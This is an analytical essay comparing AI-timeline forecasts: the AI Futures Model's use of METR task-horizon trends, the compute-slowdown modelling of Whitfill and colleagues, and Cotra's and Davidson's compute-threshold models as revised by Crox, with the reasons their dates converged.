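The largest adjustment is for AI speeding up its own development. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more compute. Algorithmic progress would speed up gradually, and by the time a superhuman coder arrived it would be 8.5 times as fast as without AI (Lifland) or 5.5 times as fast (Jurkovic). With Lifland's median settings, the model gives January 2027 under superexponential growth and September 2028 under steady growth. Without this speedup, the arithmetic above would give dates around July 2028 and July 2031.

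The path the multiplier follows as it rises was a guess, and the code computed it incorrectly. If the multiplier is 1.1 today and 8.5 at the end, the authors meant it to be 1.87 halfway, but the program gave 3.06. They later found the error and estimated that it had moved the median by about nine months.

### The horizon requirement

Lifland first estimated that a six-month horizon would be enough on the real work of an AI company, measured by how long the best human engineers take, with an 80% interval from one week to twelve years. He then multiplied six months by twenty to allow for METR's tasks being easier than real work, which gave a required horizon of ten years on those tasks. This allowance adds 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months at a steady 4.5 months each.

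Lifland's main reason for raising the horizon requirement was that METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while real projects often give little feedback. METR's human times are also longer than an expert employee's would be, because the people it timed were not always specialists and did not know the code. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Lifland noted that this gap should matter less on long tasks, where a newcomer has time to learn the background. He also thought some of the automatic scoring was harsher than real life, which is a reason to lower the requirement.

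His 80% interval for the required horizon on METR's tasks ran from one month to 1,200 years. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains that the upper end represents the possibility that METR's tasks are such a poor proxy that an AI would need a 1,200-year horizon on them to manage a few months of real work, and that nobody expects a coder to carry out a 1,200-year plan.

Jurkovic saw less need for a long horizon. By METR's measure, human professionals had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, since many gave up on longer tasks. An AI might therefore beat people at many coding jobs well before its horizon reached months. He thought an AI with a one-month horizon could automate large parts of AI research with a little help from colleagues.

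Another way to allow for the gap is to estimate each missing ability separately. Lifland and Jurkovic's second model, "benchmarks and gaps", does this, starting from the point when AI agents match the best humans on METR's eight-hour research tasks. On top of the time needed to reach a longer horizon, Lifland added three months for handling large codebases, six for working without ready-made tests, about three for juggling several projects and specialising in a company's own work, seven for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything he had overlooked. He gave this model significantly more weight than the horizon extension. Two professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave much larger numbers for some of these gaps, including 18 months for working without ready-made tests, so the separate estimates depend on judgement about as much as a single horizon requirement does.

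By December 2025, Lifland's median estimate of the required task horizon was around 125 years. A reader called this "complete overkill" for automating enough coding that experiments and research taste become the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agreed, which is part of why he set his own figure lower.

### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* replaced the AI 2027 model at the end of 2025. It also uses METR's trend, but extrapolates the horizon against the logarithm of effective compute instead of calendar time. Lifland explained in his AXRP interview that a calendar trend will overestimate progress if growth in compute and research staff slows, and underestimate it if AI automates much of the research.

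The forecasters first project how much compute and how many researchers the leading AI company will have, with growth in both slowing over time. They then assign fixed shares of the compute to training, experiments and running AI coders.

The next part of the model turns research into better software. A reader who spent about an hour discussing the model with the team wrote out its equations, and the central one is:

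growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

This β, which is unrelated to the one in METR's curve, determines how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better. If β were 1, a company whose algorithms had become twice as efficient would need twice the research effort to keep improving them at the same percentage rate. Research effort is the product of research taste and the rate at which the company runs experiments, which depends on coding labour and computer time. The model multiplies software efficiency by training compute to get effective compute.

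To connect effective compute to the time horizon, the forecasters simulate past progress with human researchers alone. They use the simulation to estimate roughly how much effective compute the leading developer had on each date, and they take the horizon on the same date from METR's data. Suppose effective compute grew tenfold a year while the horizon doubled twice a year. Each doubling would then have required half an order of magnitude of effective compute. The forecasters extend this relation until the horizon reaches the length required for an Automated Coder, and the effective compute at that point becomes the threshold. They can also add a gap in effective compute to allow for abilities that METR's tasks do not test. Brendan Halstead, one of the developers, told a reader that the model uses the time horizon only to find this threshold, and that a method such as biological anchors could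 be used instead.

AI begins to help with coding before it reaches the Automated Coder threshold. The model assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute, reaching 100% at the threshold. The forecasters fit the curve's slope to their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today. The extra coding labour speeds up software progress, in a feedback loop like the one in Davidson's model.

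The loop is weak at first. If AI did half of the coding tasks instantly and for free, total coding output would rise by a factor of at most 2.8 under the model's default settings, because the other half would still need people. The model then takes roughly the square root of this factor, which gives about 1.7, because doubling the number of coders accomplishes less than doubling their speed. Research speeds up by less than that, since experiments also need computer time, which coders cannot replace.

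The forecasters run the simulation forward until effective compute reaches the threshold, which gives a date. They repeat this many times with inputs drawn from their uncertainty ranges, and the resulting dates form a probability distribution. Lifland and Kokotajlo each use their own inputs, then adjust the results by judgement.

### Why growth might be superexponential

In the AI Futures Model, Lifland gives a 90% probability to superexponential growth in the time horizon, twice the probability he gave in April 2025. One parameter sets how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) each doubling of the time horizon requires relative to the previous one. If the parameter is 0.9 and the first doubling requires 0.5 OOMs, the second requires 0.45 and the third about 0.4.

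Lifland's main argument is that AI will eventually do better than people on tasks of every length. An agent that succeeded at nearly all tasks, however long, would have an infinite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so the curve has to steepen at some point, and he thinks it is more likely to do so gradually than in a sudden jump. If he is right, newer agents' success rates should fall less sharply as tasks get longer. In the interview he said this did not seem to be happening yet.

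The second argument is that an agent has less to learn at each step as tasks get longer. Going from one-minute to five-minute tasks takes many new pieces of knowledge, but going from 100-year to 500-year tasks takes few, because an agent that can manage a century-long project can already plan, notice its mistakes and change course. *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls these abilities "meta-skills", which let people split a project of any length into shorter ones. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that growth is already superexponential for easily checked software tasks, because agents can keep finding and fixing their errors until the work passes.

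The faster doubling since 2024 fits the theory but is weak evidence for it. Kokotajlo pointed out that progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, including ones that nobody expects to grow superexponentially. Lifland was reluctant to rely on past data because he would expect the curve to steepen eventually whatever the recent trend. He set the parameter mostly by estimating how hard various jumps in task length would be, without checking what those estimates implied for the forecast, and then choosing the value that best matched them.

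A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project blog called superexponential trends "unphysical" and said the main argument for them sets too high a bar for superhuman AI. In the physicist's view, a superhuman AI needs only a horizon longer than any task one person could complete in a lifetime. Forty years of full-time work is 80,000 hours, fewer than 14 doublings from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, and steady doubling every 197 days would get there in about seven and a half years. Kokotajlo replied that people would still have to hire humans for sufficiently longer tasks, so anyone who prefers steady doubling has to interpret the time horizon differently.

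METR's definition also weakens the argument from infinity because, as Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged in 2025, METR grades agents on whether they succeed, not on whether they do better than people. People also succeed less often on longer tasks, so an AI that beat them at every length could still have a finite horizon. Lifland has since adopted a definition that assumes the human always finishes eventually, which makes an infinite horizon easier to defend. When METR first compared growth curves, an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

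Even if the curve must steepen eventually, the date would not change if it steepened only after the horizon had passed the requirement for an Automated Coder. The skills argument is therefore more relevant to the forecast than the argument from infinity, because it suggests that doublings get easier throughout. But it rests on untested intuitions about century-long tasks, and Lifland named the difficulty of setting the shape as one of the method's two biggest limitations. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the shape parameter alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

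### Why the new model gave later dates

With Lifland's median inputs and superexponential growth in both models, the AI 2027 model gave January 2027 as the arrival date of the superhuman coder, and the AI Futures Model gave December 2031. The developers attributed the five-year difference to four changes.

About two years of the change came from a smaller speedup from AI before full coding automation. The old model implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research forever, software efficiency would also grow twice as fast forever. In the new model, the extra growth fades because further improvements get harder to find. Lifland made a version of this correction in May 2025, which delayed the old model's median by 13 months. The new model also assumes that AI systems partway to a superhuman coder help less than the old model assumed. The coding error accounted for about half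 of that reduction, and a more pessimistic assumption for the rest.

Slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and staff added about a year. Including the compute that researchers need for experiments also added about a year, because the old model had treated labour as the only input to software progress.

The last year of the five-year delay came from new estimates of the inputs, mostly those that govern how fast the horizon grows. About 0.6 years of that came from new measurements showing the 80% horizon growing more slowly than Lifland's earlier settings had predicted. The calculation left out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50% success because the model uses only 80% horizons. Nearly all of the delay therefore came from changes in how the developers modelled research and its inputs, and only a little from what AI agents had done in the meantime.

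## Is a task-horizon forecast a compute forecast in another form?

The AI Futures Model is a compute forecast that uses task horizons. Like Cotra's model, it projects when effective compute will cross a threshold, so new assumptions about compute and research could move its date by years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* bases the size of the threshold on METR's horizon trend instead of the human brain, because it judges the trend to be a better guide now. In most of the model's simulations, better software contributes more of the progress towards the threshold than extra computing power does.

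Extrapolating METR's task-horizon trend over time, as Kwa and colleagues did, requires no compute figures. But if the horizon lengthened because compute grew, the forecast holds only while compute keeps growing at its past pace.

### From compute to the time horizon

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker worked out this dependence in November 2025 in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They begin by assuming that effective compute alone determines the horizon:

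Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is the compute used to train the model, and A is the gain from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. A second equation describes how algorithms improve:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. λ sets how strongly extra experiments speed up research, and β sets how much harder further gains become as algorithms improve. The AI Futures Model's equation for software has the same form, but its measure of research effort includes coders and research taste as well as compute.

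When E grows steadily, A settles into steady growth too. If A^β were rising more slowly than E^λ, the right-hand side would increase, and algorithms would improve faster until the two rates matched. They match when:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

Compute has been growing so fast that, by the paper's estimate, half of any departure from this rate disappears within months.

Effective compute grows at the sum of the growth rates of C and A. To get the growth rate of the horizon, multiply that sum by γ, the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. If a company splits its R&D compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, C and E both grow as fast as the total, and the result is:

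growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R&D compute

So far γ could change as models get bigger. Whitfill and colleagues then observe that the time horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025. Under their equations, this is possible only if γ is constant. That makes F a power law, with the horizon proportional to effective compute raised to the power γ. If the growth rate of R&D compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon therefore halves as well.

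The observed trends are weaker support than the algebra suggests, because two trends can be steady over the same six years for unrelated reasons. The compute series also relies on guesses about which chips OpenAI used, how heavily it used them and what it paid. The horizon's growth rate no longer looks constant either. In METR's January 2026 figures, the doubling time since 2024 is roughly half the long-run one, so unless growth in R&D compute sped up to match, γ or the return to research must have changed.

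### Leaving out researchers

The proportional result also depends on E being the only input to research. Whitfill and colleagues call this assumption contestable and say they made it partly to keep the mathematics simple. It excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers improve algorithms faster and faster without more compute, because adding researchers changes nothing in their equation. They accept that the model would stop working once such a feedback loop began.

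In an appendix, they add human researchers to the equation, using estimates for OpenAI that give labour about two thirds of the weight in research and compute one third. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The change is small because staff numbers grow slowly, but AI labour might grow much faster. By a rough calculation with the same formula and estimates, if AI raised the growth of research labour from 1.6-fold to tenfold a year, the horizon would gain about 0.8 extra doublings a year with no extra compute. A seven-month doubling time gives 1.7 doublings a year, so this would increase the rate by almost half. The formula may overstate what AI researchers would contribute, since it lets labour substitute for scarce compute without limit. Even so, the assumption is awkward for forecasting automated AI research,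 because it leaves out the labour of automated researchers.

### A test on two families of models

Researchers can test whether γ is constant without waiting for a compute slowdown. Meta released Llama 3.1 and Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in several sizes, with nearly the same training algorithms within each family, so A is fixed within a family and only C varies. If γ is constant, the horizon should rise with training compute along a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in both families.

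Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the horizons from the models' benchmark scores. For Llama, they also had direct measurements on METR's tasks, though these were less careful than METR's usual ones. They fitted 30 data points with one shared slope and a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope accounted for about 91% of the variation that the starting levels left unexplained (R² = 0.906), over roughly four orders of magnitude of training compute.

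At the highest levels of compute, the horizons levelled off. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, had little data for its size. To adjust for this, the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training loss under the Chinchilla scaling law. The fit improved to 0.949. A curve that flattens as compute grows fit better still, at 0.972, though its extra parameter makes a close fit easier. The researchers judged the results broadly consistent with the theory but not decisive, because the study covered only two model families and the horizons showed some sign of flattening.

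The fitted slope was 0.454. With the same algorithms, ten times as much training compute would multiply the horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8, so one doubling of the horizon takes about 0.66 OOMs of training compute. Any horizon growth that training compute doesn't explain must come from A, so the slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. By this estimate, algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. That is close to estimates made in other ways, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about twofold to about 37-fold.

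### What a compute slowdown would do

To turn the theory into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues multiplied the horizon's past growth rate by the ratio of future to past compute growth. They based future growth on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported in the press in September 2025. They assumed that growth would then continue at its 2029–2030 rate and that chips would keep getting cheaper at the same pace as before. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as it has in the past until around 2028, then grows more slowly.

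With slower compute growth, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, the same milestone is delayed by seven years, because the 80% horizon is always shorter and more of its growth to one month happens during the slowdown. For example, if the horizon doubles every seven months for three years and then every fourteen months because compute growth has halved, a milestone five doublings away arrives before the slowdown and is not delayed. A milestone that is 2.3 doublings past the start of the slowdown arrives 16 months late, and 2.3 doublings is roughly the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons.

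The delay also depends on the shape of F. When the researchers used the flattening curve, a one-week horizon at 50% success was delayed by seven years instead of two, because each doubling needed more compute than the last. If γ rises with scale, the delays are shorter than in their main forecast. The superexponential growth that the AI Futures Model usually assumes amounts to a rising γ. The Llama and Qwen results somewhat favour flattening, and the faster doubling since 2024 somewhat favours a rising γ, but neither is strong evidence about horizons of months or years.

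### Converting doublings into orders of magnitude

The two kinds of forecast share one conversion:

OOMs per doubling = OOMs of effective compute per year × doubling time in years

Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute grows by a round twelvefold a year, or 1.08 OOMs. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a slightly lower estimate from Epoch of 10.7-fold, based on 3.6 times as much compute and algorithms three times as efficient each year. If the horizon doubles every seven months, each doubling takes 0.63 OOMs of effective compute. If it doubles every four months, each takes 0.36.

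A 16-hour horizon, about the limit of METR's reliable measurements, must double seven times to reach about 2,000 hours, or one work-year. Those doublings require about 4.4 orders of magnitude more compute at the slower rate and about 2.5 at the faster one.

The 0.63 estimated from growth over time is close to the 0.66 slope estimated by comparing large and small Llama and Qwen models of the same generation. This is mildly reassuring because the two estimates use different data.

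The drop from 0.63 to 0.36 OOMs per doubling is harder to interpret. Each doubling may now require less effective compute, which would support superexponential growth. Or each doubling may still require 0.63 OOMs, in which case effective compute must have grown about 77-fold a year. With training compute growing 3.6-fold, algorithms would have had to become more than twenty times as efficient every year. Forecasters can't easily tell which explanation is right, because algorithmic efficiency (A) can only be measured through model performance. The new kind of training that companies scaled up after 2024 is consistent with either explanation.

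The conversion also places a horizon requirement on Cotra's compute scale. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and six years of growth at Epoch's rate would bring the largest training runs to roughly 10^29 effective FLOP, measured against 2020 algorithms. If models at that level have horizons of about 16 hours, a one-year horizon requires about 3 × 10^31 effective FLOP at the lower rate of compute per doubling and about 3 × 10^33 at the higher one. Both fall between the medians of Cotra's short-horizon and medium-horizon anchors.

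Lifland's median requirement of 125 years is about seven doublings longer still. It would put the threshold at about 10^34 or nearly 10^38 effective FLOP if every doubling took the same proportional increase in effective compute. The choice of horizon requirement can therefore move the threshold about as far as the choice among Cotra's neural-network anchors.

### Two meanings of "horizon"

The names of those anchors can be confused with METR's time horizon. Cotra's effective horizon length, the H in her formula, is about how soon trainers get useful feedback on a model, while METR's time horizon is about what the finished model can do. Cotra now uses "time horizon" in METR's sense, as in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

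A model trained with a short H can have a long time horizon. Cotra gave the example of OpenAI's Dota program, which played the video game well with an effective horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty. Its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. Trainers can also reward early steps that they know will help later, as parents praise a child for doing homework. A model that learns the rules of arithmetic from short sums may be able to do sums of any length.

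Cotra argued that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution improved that ability over generations lasting months or years, so trainers might need equally long trials to tell which of two models learns better.

H is an average over everything in the training run, so it is very sensitive to the mix of timescales. Cotra considered a run in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of the remainder to the next, and so on up to 32 years. H is about 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

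*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) found that the number of samples a model needed to learn a task by trial and error was a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the task's horizon. Lengthening a short horizon therefore adds little compute at first, but eventually compute rises in proportion to the horizon, as it does in Cotra's formula.

The two horizons also affect the threshold differently. In Cotra's formula, making H ten times longer adds one OOM to the training requirement. Making the required METR horizon ten times longer takes 3.3 doublings, which adds 2.1 OOMs at 0.63 OOMs per doubling, or 1.2 OOMs at 0.36.

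In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander combines the two kinds of forecast. He interprets Cotra's short, medium and long anchors as the lengths of time over which an AI must be able to plan. METR's data show that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, but none of these systems is transformative. He concludes that the data rule out the shortest anchor.

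They do show that an AI with a time horizon of only seconds is not transformative, but this is consistent with Cotra's short-horizon anchor. The anchor is the hypothesis that developers could train a transformative model with feedback every few seconds or minutes, given around 10^31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If a developer spent that much effective compute on short-horizon training and got a much less capable model, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. By the rough calculation above, the largest runs are still about two OOMs short of that amount.

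If anything, the hours-long tasks that agents now complete are mild evidence for the shorter anchors, because language models learn much of what they know by predicting the next word, which has a very short horizon. The evidence is mild because companies now also reward models for completing whole tasks, which lengthens the effective horizon, H, by an amount outsiders don't know. METR's tasks also don't test whether an AI can pick up a new field over months, which was Cotra's main reason for taking long horizons seriously.

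Alexander adds that the choice among these anchors matters little compared with twelve OOMs of compounding growth. But seven of those OOMs lie between the short and long medians, and covering them would take almost seven years even at Epoch's faster growth rate.

### When the two forecasts come apart

As long as effective compute grows at a constant rate and each doubling costs the same, the two methods give the same date for any given horizon. Counting doublings on the calendar or counting OOMs of effective compute is then the same calculation in different units. If compute slows, the results separate. The table converts the seven doublings from 16 to about 2,000 hours into years:

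| Growth in effective compute | At 0.63 OOMs per doubling | At 0.36 OOMs per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Twelvefold a year | 4.1 years | 2.3 years |
| Fourfold a year | 7.3 years | 4.2 years |
| Twofold a year | 14.6 years | 8.4 years |

A forecaster who extends the task-horizon trend over calendar time would give the dates in the top row regardless of what happened to compute, and so is implicitly forecasting that the compute build-out will continue. The AI Futures Model and compute-threshold models avoid this problem because they project compute first.

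The forecasts also differ when the horizon grows without more training compute. That could happen if AI researchers find better algorithms, or if developers let models think for longer about each task, which uses compute that Whitfill and colleagues leave out of their totals. If such changes add two doublings of the horizon, at seven months each, a task-horizon forecast immediately moves 14 months earlier. A compute-threshold forecast doesn't change until the forecaster counts the two doublings as algorithmic progress. They are then equivalent to an 18-fold gain in efficiency (1.26 OOMs), which at twelvefold annual growth also brings the date forward by 14 months.

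The two methods agree again once the compute-threshold forecaster has counted the gain, provided that the longer horizon reflects progress towards automating research. If agents have improved mainly on well-specified software tasks like METR's, the compute-threshold forecaster is right not to change the date.

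## Do the two methods give the same date?

A task-horizon forecast and a compute-threshold forecast give the same date if effective compute grows steadily and both forecasters have the same level of capability in mind. Published forecasts use different growth rates, thresholds and milestones, so their dates could be decades apart, as they would have been in 2020. The dates have since moved much closer together. Cotra's first median was about 2050, while the medians published since the start of 2025 fall between 2027 and 2034.

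### The published dates

Some of these dates are model outputs, and others are a forecaster's overall view after adjusting for what the model leaves out. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model with Lifland's inputs gave late 2030 for an Automated Coder. He moved this to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo moved his date from 2029 to 2030.

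*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives the date from Davidson's 2023 forecast as 2040, while *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives it as 2043. Both are probably right, because 2040 seems to be the result of one run with Davidson's preferred settings and 2043 the median of many runs with varied inputs.

The latest Automated Coder medians come from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November 2026 the group switched its main forecast to the next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher.

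| Forecast | Published | Milestone | Model output | Overall view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, biological anchors | 2020 | Transformative AI | 2052 | About 2050 |
| Cotra | 2022 | Transformative AI | – | 2040 |
| Davidson | 2023 | AGI | 2040 or 2043 | – |
| Crox's re-run of Davidson's model | 2025 | AGI | About 2030 | – |
| GATE | 2025 | AGI | 2034 | – |
| AI 2027 model, Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030 |
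| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo | December 2025 | Automated Coder | 2029 | 2030 |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland | December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | – | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder | – | Mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Automated Coder | About December 2027 | November 2027 |
| Halstead | August 2026 | Automated Coder | – | January 2029 |
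| Lifland | August 2026 | Automated Coder | – | January 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | February 2027 | During 2027 |

The year in AI 2027's title is earlier than most of its authors' median forecasts for the intelligence explosion. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) explains that Kokotajlo's median slipped to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members of the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, so the post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

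Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later, then earlier. From 2022 his median for AGI was 2027. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025 and to the end of 2029 that August. His median for an Automated Coder then moved from 2030 to mid-2028 to November 2027 within eight months. The exact size of the first of those two changes is unclear, because the AI Futures Project gave his earlier median as late 2029 when it announced the change in April 2026.

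The medians also hide most of the disagreement between the three authors in August. The dates by which they give a 10% chance of an Automated Coder fall between January and June 2027, but their 90% dates are April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. All three think coding automation could be very close, but they differ over how long it might take if it isn't.

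The August forecasts also assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible. Before August, the forecasters had not settled whether to allow for a deliberate slowdown, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its earlier documents implied one thing while some forecasters assumed the other. Part of the shift towards earlier dates may come from this clarification.

### Equal dates for different milestones

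John Crox re-ran Davidson's model in 2025 and got full automation around 2030. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's overall median for an Automated Coder was also 2030, but the two forecasts disagree because they give the same date for different milestones. Full automation means AI can do any task that people were paid to do in 2020, at a competitive price and after at most a year of adapting it to the job. An Automated Coder can do all the coding at a leading company, but people there may still be better at choosing experiments, and most other work may have changed little.

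To compare the dates, we have to add the time between milestones. In Kokotajlo's December 2025 forecast, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was about a year after the median date for the Automated Coder. In his August 2026 forecast, the gap was about fourteen months. Lifland gave a 30% chance that going from Automated Coder to superintelligence takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. Davidson's model has a similar interval. Its simulated AI finishes automating research one to two years before it can do everything else, because AI research is easier to automate than work that needs robots or factories.

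Adding two or three years to Lifland's mid-2032 median gives 2034 or 2035 for superintelligence. Adding medians is a rough method, but the result is close to GATE's 2034 for AGI, which should come somewhat earlier than superintelligence. Kokotajlo's December medians imply roughly 2031 or 2032, and Crox's re-run gave an earlier date than either. By the end of 2025, the two families' dates overlapped, and the compute-threshold models no longer gave consistently later ones.

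That changed again in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Every compute-threshold median in the table is later than that.

Cotra's milestone is the hardest to place on the ladder because she defined transformative AI by its effect on the world, which must be on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. That effect could come years after AI can do the work if companies adopt it slowly, or before full automation if automating most of the work is enough.

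### Why the compute-threshold dates moved

Crox changed two things in Davidson's model. The first was the growth rate of effective compute, which the original interactive version set at about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch had since measured training compute growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms becoming about three times as efficient each year, so effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year. Entering this faster growth on cautious settings moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

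The second change lowered the threshold. Davidson's best guess was 10^36 effective FLOP, based on Cotra's comparisons with the brain. Crox started from existing AI systems. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and were at about 10^27 effective FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms.

He then used Davidson's estimate of how much more compute the remaining tasks would take. In Davidson's model, it takes two OOMs to go from automating 1% of tasks to automating 20%, and four more to reach 100%. If the share rises by a constant factor per OOM over the first stretch, 2.5% is about 0.6 OOMs past 1%, so 5.4 OOMs remain. That puts the threshold at roughly 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, almost four OOMs below Davidson's figure. With the original growth rate, the lower threshold moves full automation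 from 2040 to 2032. With the changed growth rate as well, the date is late 2028.

Crox called the first correction uncontroversial and the second more debatable. The guess of 2.5% matters less than the size of the gap, which is still Davidson's judgement. If the true share in late 2024 was 1%, the threshold would be 10^33, and if it was 10%, about 3 × 10^31. At twelvefold annual growth, those thresholds are only about seventeen months apart. When Crox widened the gap from six OOMs to eight for a pessimistic scenario, and started from 1%, the threshold rose to 10^35.

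He also doubted that twelvefold growth could last, because continuing it past about 2030 would require nearly a trillion dollars' worth of data centres. He therefore sketched three scenarios with different rates of slowdown. Full automation came in 2026 in the aggressive scenario, which assumed no slowdown, in 2027 or 2028 in the central one, and in 2035 in the conservative one. The average was about 2030. Crox later accepted a reader's point that a company may spend closer to 5% than 50% of its computing budget on any one training run. In that case, a run that looks affordable in the model would need a far larger total budget.

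### Assumed and observed growth

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander explains why Cotra's date now looks about twenty years too late. He says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold.

Alexander's figure of 3.6-fold a year looks too high for the forecasters' assumption. The inputs Cotra used for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.5-fold a year, and Crox gives the same figure for Davidson's original model. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the observed growth in training compute alone, so he may have mixed up the two numbers. If so, the forecasters' error was larger than he says. Growth of 10.7-fold a year adds 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.56 at 3.6-fold and 0.40 at 2.5-fold.

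Most of the error came from algorithms, which Cotra and Davidson expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. She relied mostly on a 2020 study of image classifiers. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, had halved about every sixteen months, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year.

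She then assumed slower progress than that, reasoning that researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more easily than something nobody has built. Even without that adjustment, her figure would have been 1.7-fold a year, well below threefold. Alexander attributes the gap to the choice of task, since matching AlexNet is easy and researchers had already found most of the compute savings. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress could be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

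### How the date depends on growth and the threshold

We can use the formula that both methods share to see how much each of Crox's corrections matters. From 10^27 effective FLOP at the end of 2024, Crox's threshold of 2 × 10^32 is 5.3 OOMs away and Davidson's 10^36 is nine OOMs away. Twelvefold annual growth covers 1.08 OOMs per year, and 2.5-fold growth covers 0.40. The table gives the resulting dates alongside those from Crox's runs of the full model.

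| Threshold (effective FLOP) | Growth per year | Years from end of 2024 | Date by the formula | Date from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36 | 2.5-fold | 22.6 | 2047 | 2040 |
| 10^36 | 12-fold | 8.3 | 2033 | Late 2034 |
| 2 × 10^32 | 2.5-fold | 13.3 | 2038 | 2032 |
| 2 × 10^32 | 12-fold | 4.9 | Late 2029 | Late 2028 |

The full model usually gives the earlier date, because AI speeds up research and attracts investment on the way to the threshold. The exception is the case with the high threshold and fast growth, probably because growth in Davidson's model slows once a single training run can't take a larger share of the world's AI chips, whereas the formula assumes constant growth.

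The higher threshold adds 9.3 years at 2.5-fold growth but only 3.4 years at twelvefold growth. Some of the convergence since 2020 therefore comes from assuming faster growth. Forecasters who assume fast growth will get dates within a few years of each other even if their thresholds differ by a factor of several thousand. Similar dates are weak evidence that forecasters agree about how much compute it takes to automate research.

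### Is the agreement independent confirmation?

Two methods that agree confirm each other only if they are unlikely to share the same mistakes. The compute-threshold models don't meet this condition for their growth figures, because Crox took his from Epoch, which also built GATE. Some critics think Epoch overestimates algorithmic progress because it counts efficiency gains in running existing models as if they made new models more capable. If they are right, compute-threshold dates based on Epoch's figures are too early.

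The same mistake would cause less error in a model that extrapolates the time horizon against effective compute. Overestimating past growth also makes each doubling of the horizon seem to require more effective compute. That raises the threshold, and the two errors roughly cancel as long as growth continues at the same rate. This is a reason to count the methods as partly independent.

The evidence for the threshold overlaps more. Crox based his estimate of present automation partly on METR's tests, in which late-2024 agents did as well on research engineering tasks as people who worked for about four hours. His second correction therefore adds to the compute-threshold model the same kind of evidence that the task-horizon models start from, measured by the same organisation. The first correction used no agent tests and moved Davidson's date only to late 2034. The further move to 2028 depends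 on Crox's judgement of what AI agents could already do.

The forecasters also know each other and borrow each other's estimates. Mother Jones describes the people who worry most about catastrophic risks from AI as "a small world". Crox, for example, thanked Davidson, among others, for extensive discussion of the re-run. This is normal in a small research field and probably catches mistakes, but it also lets one person's view influence several forecasts.

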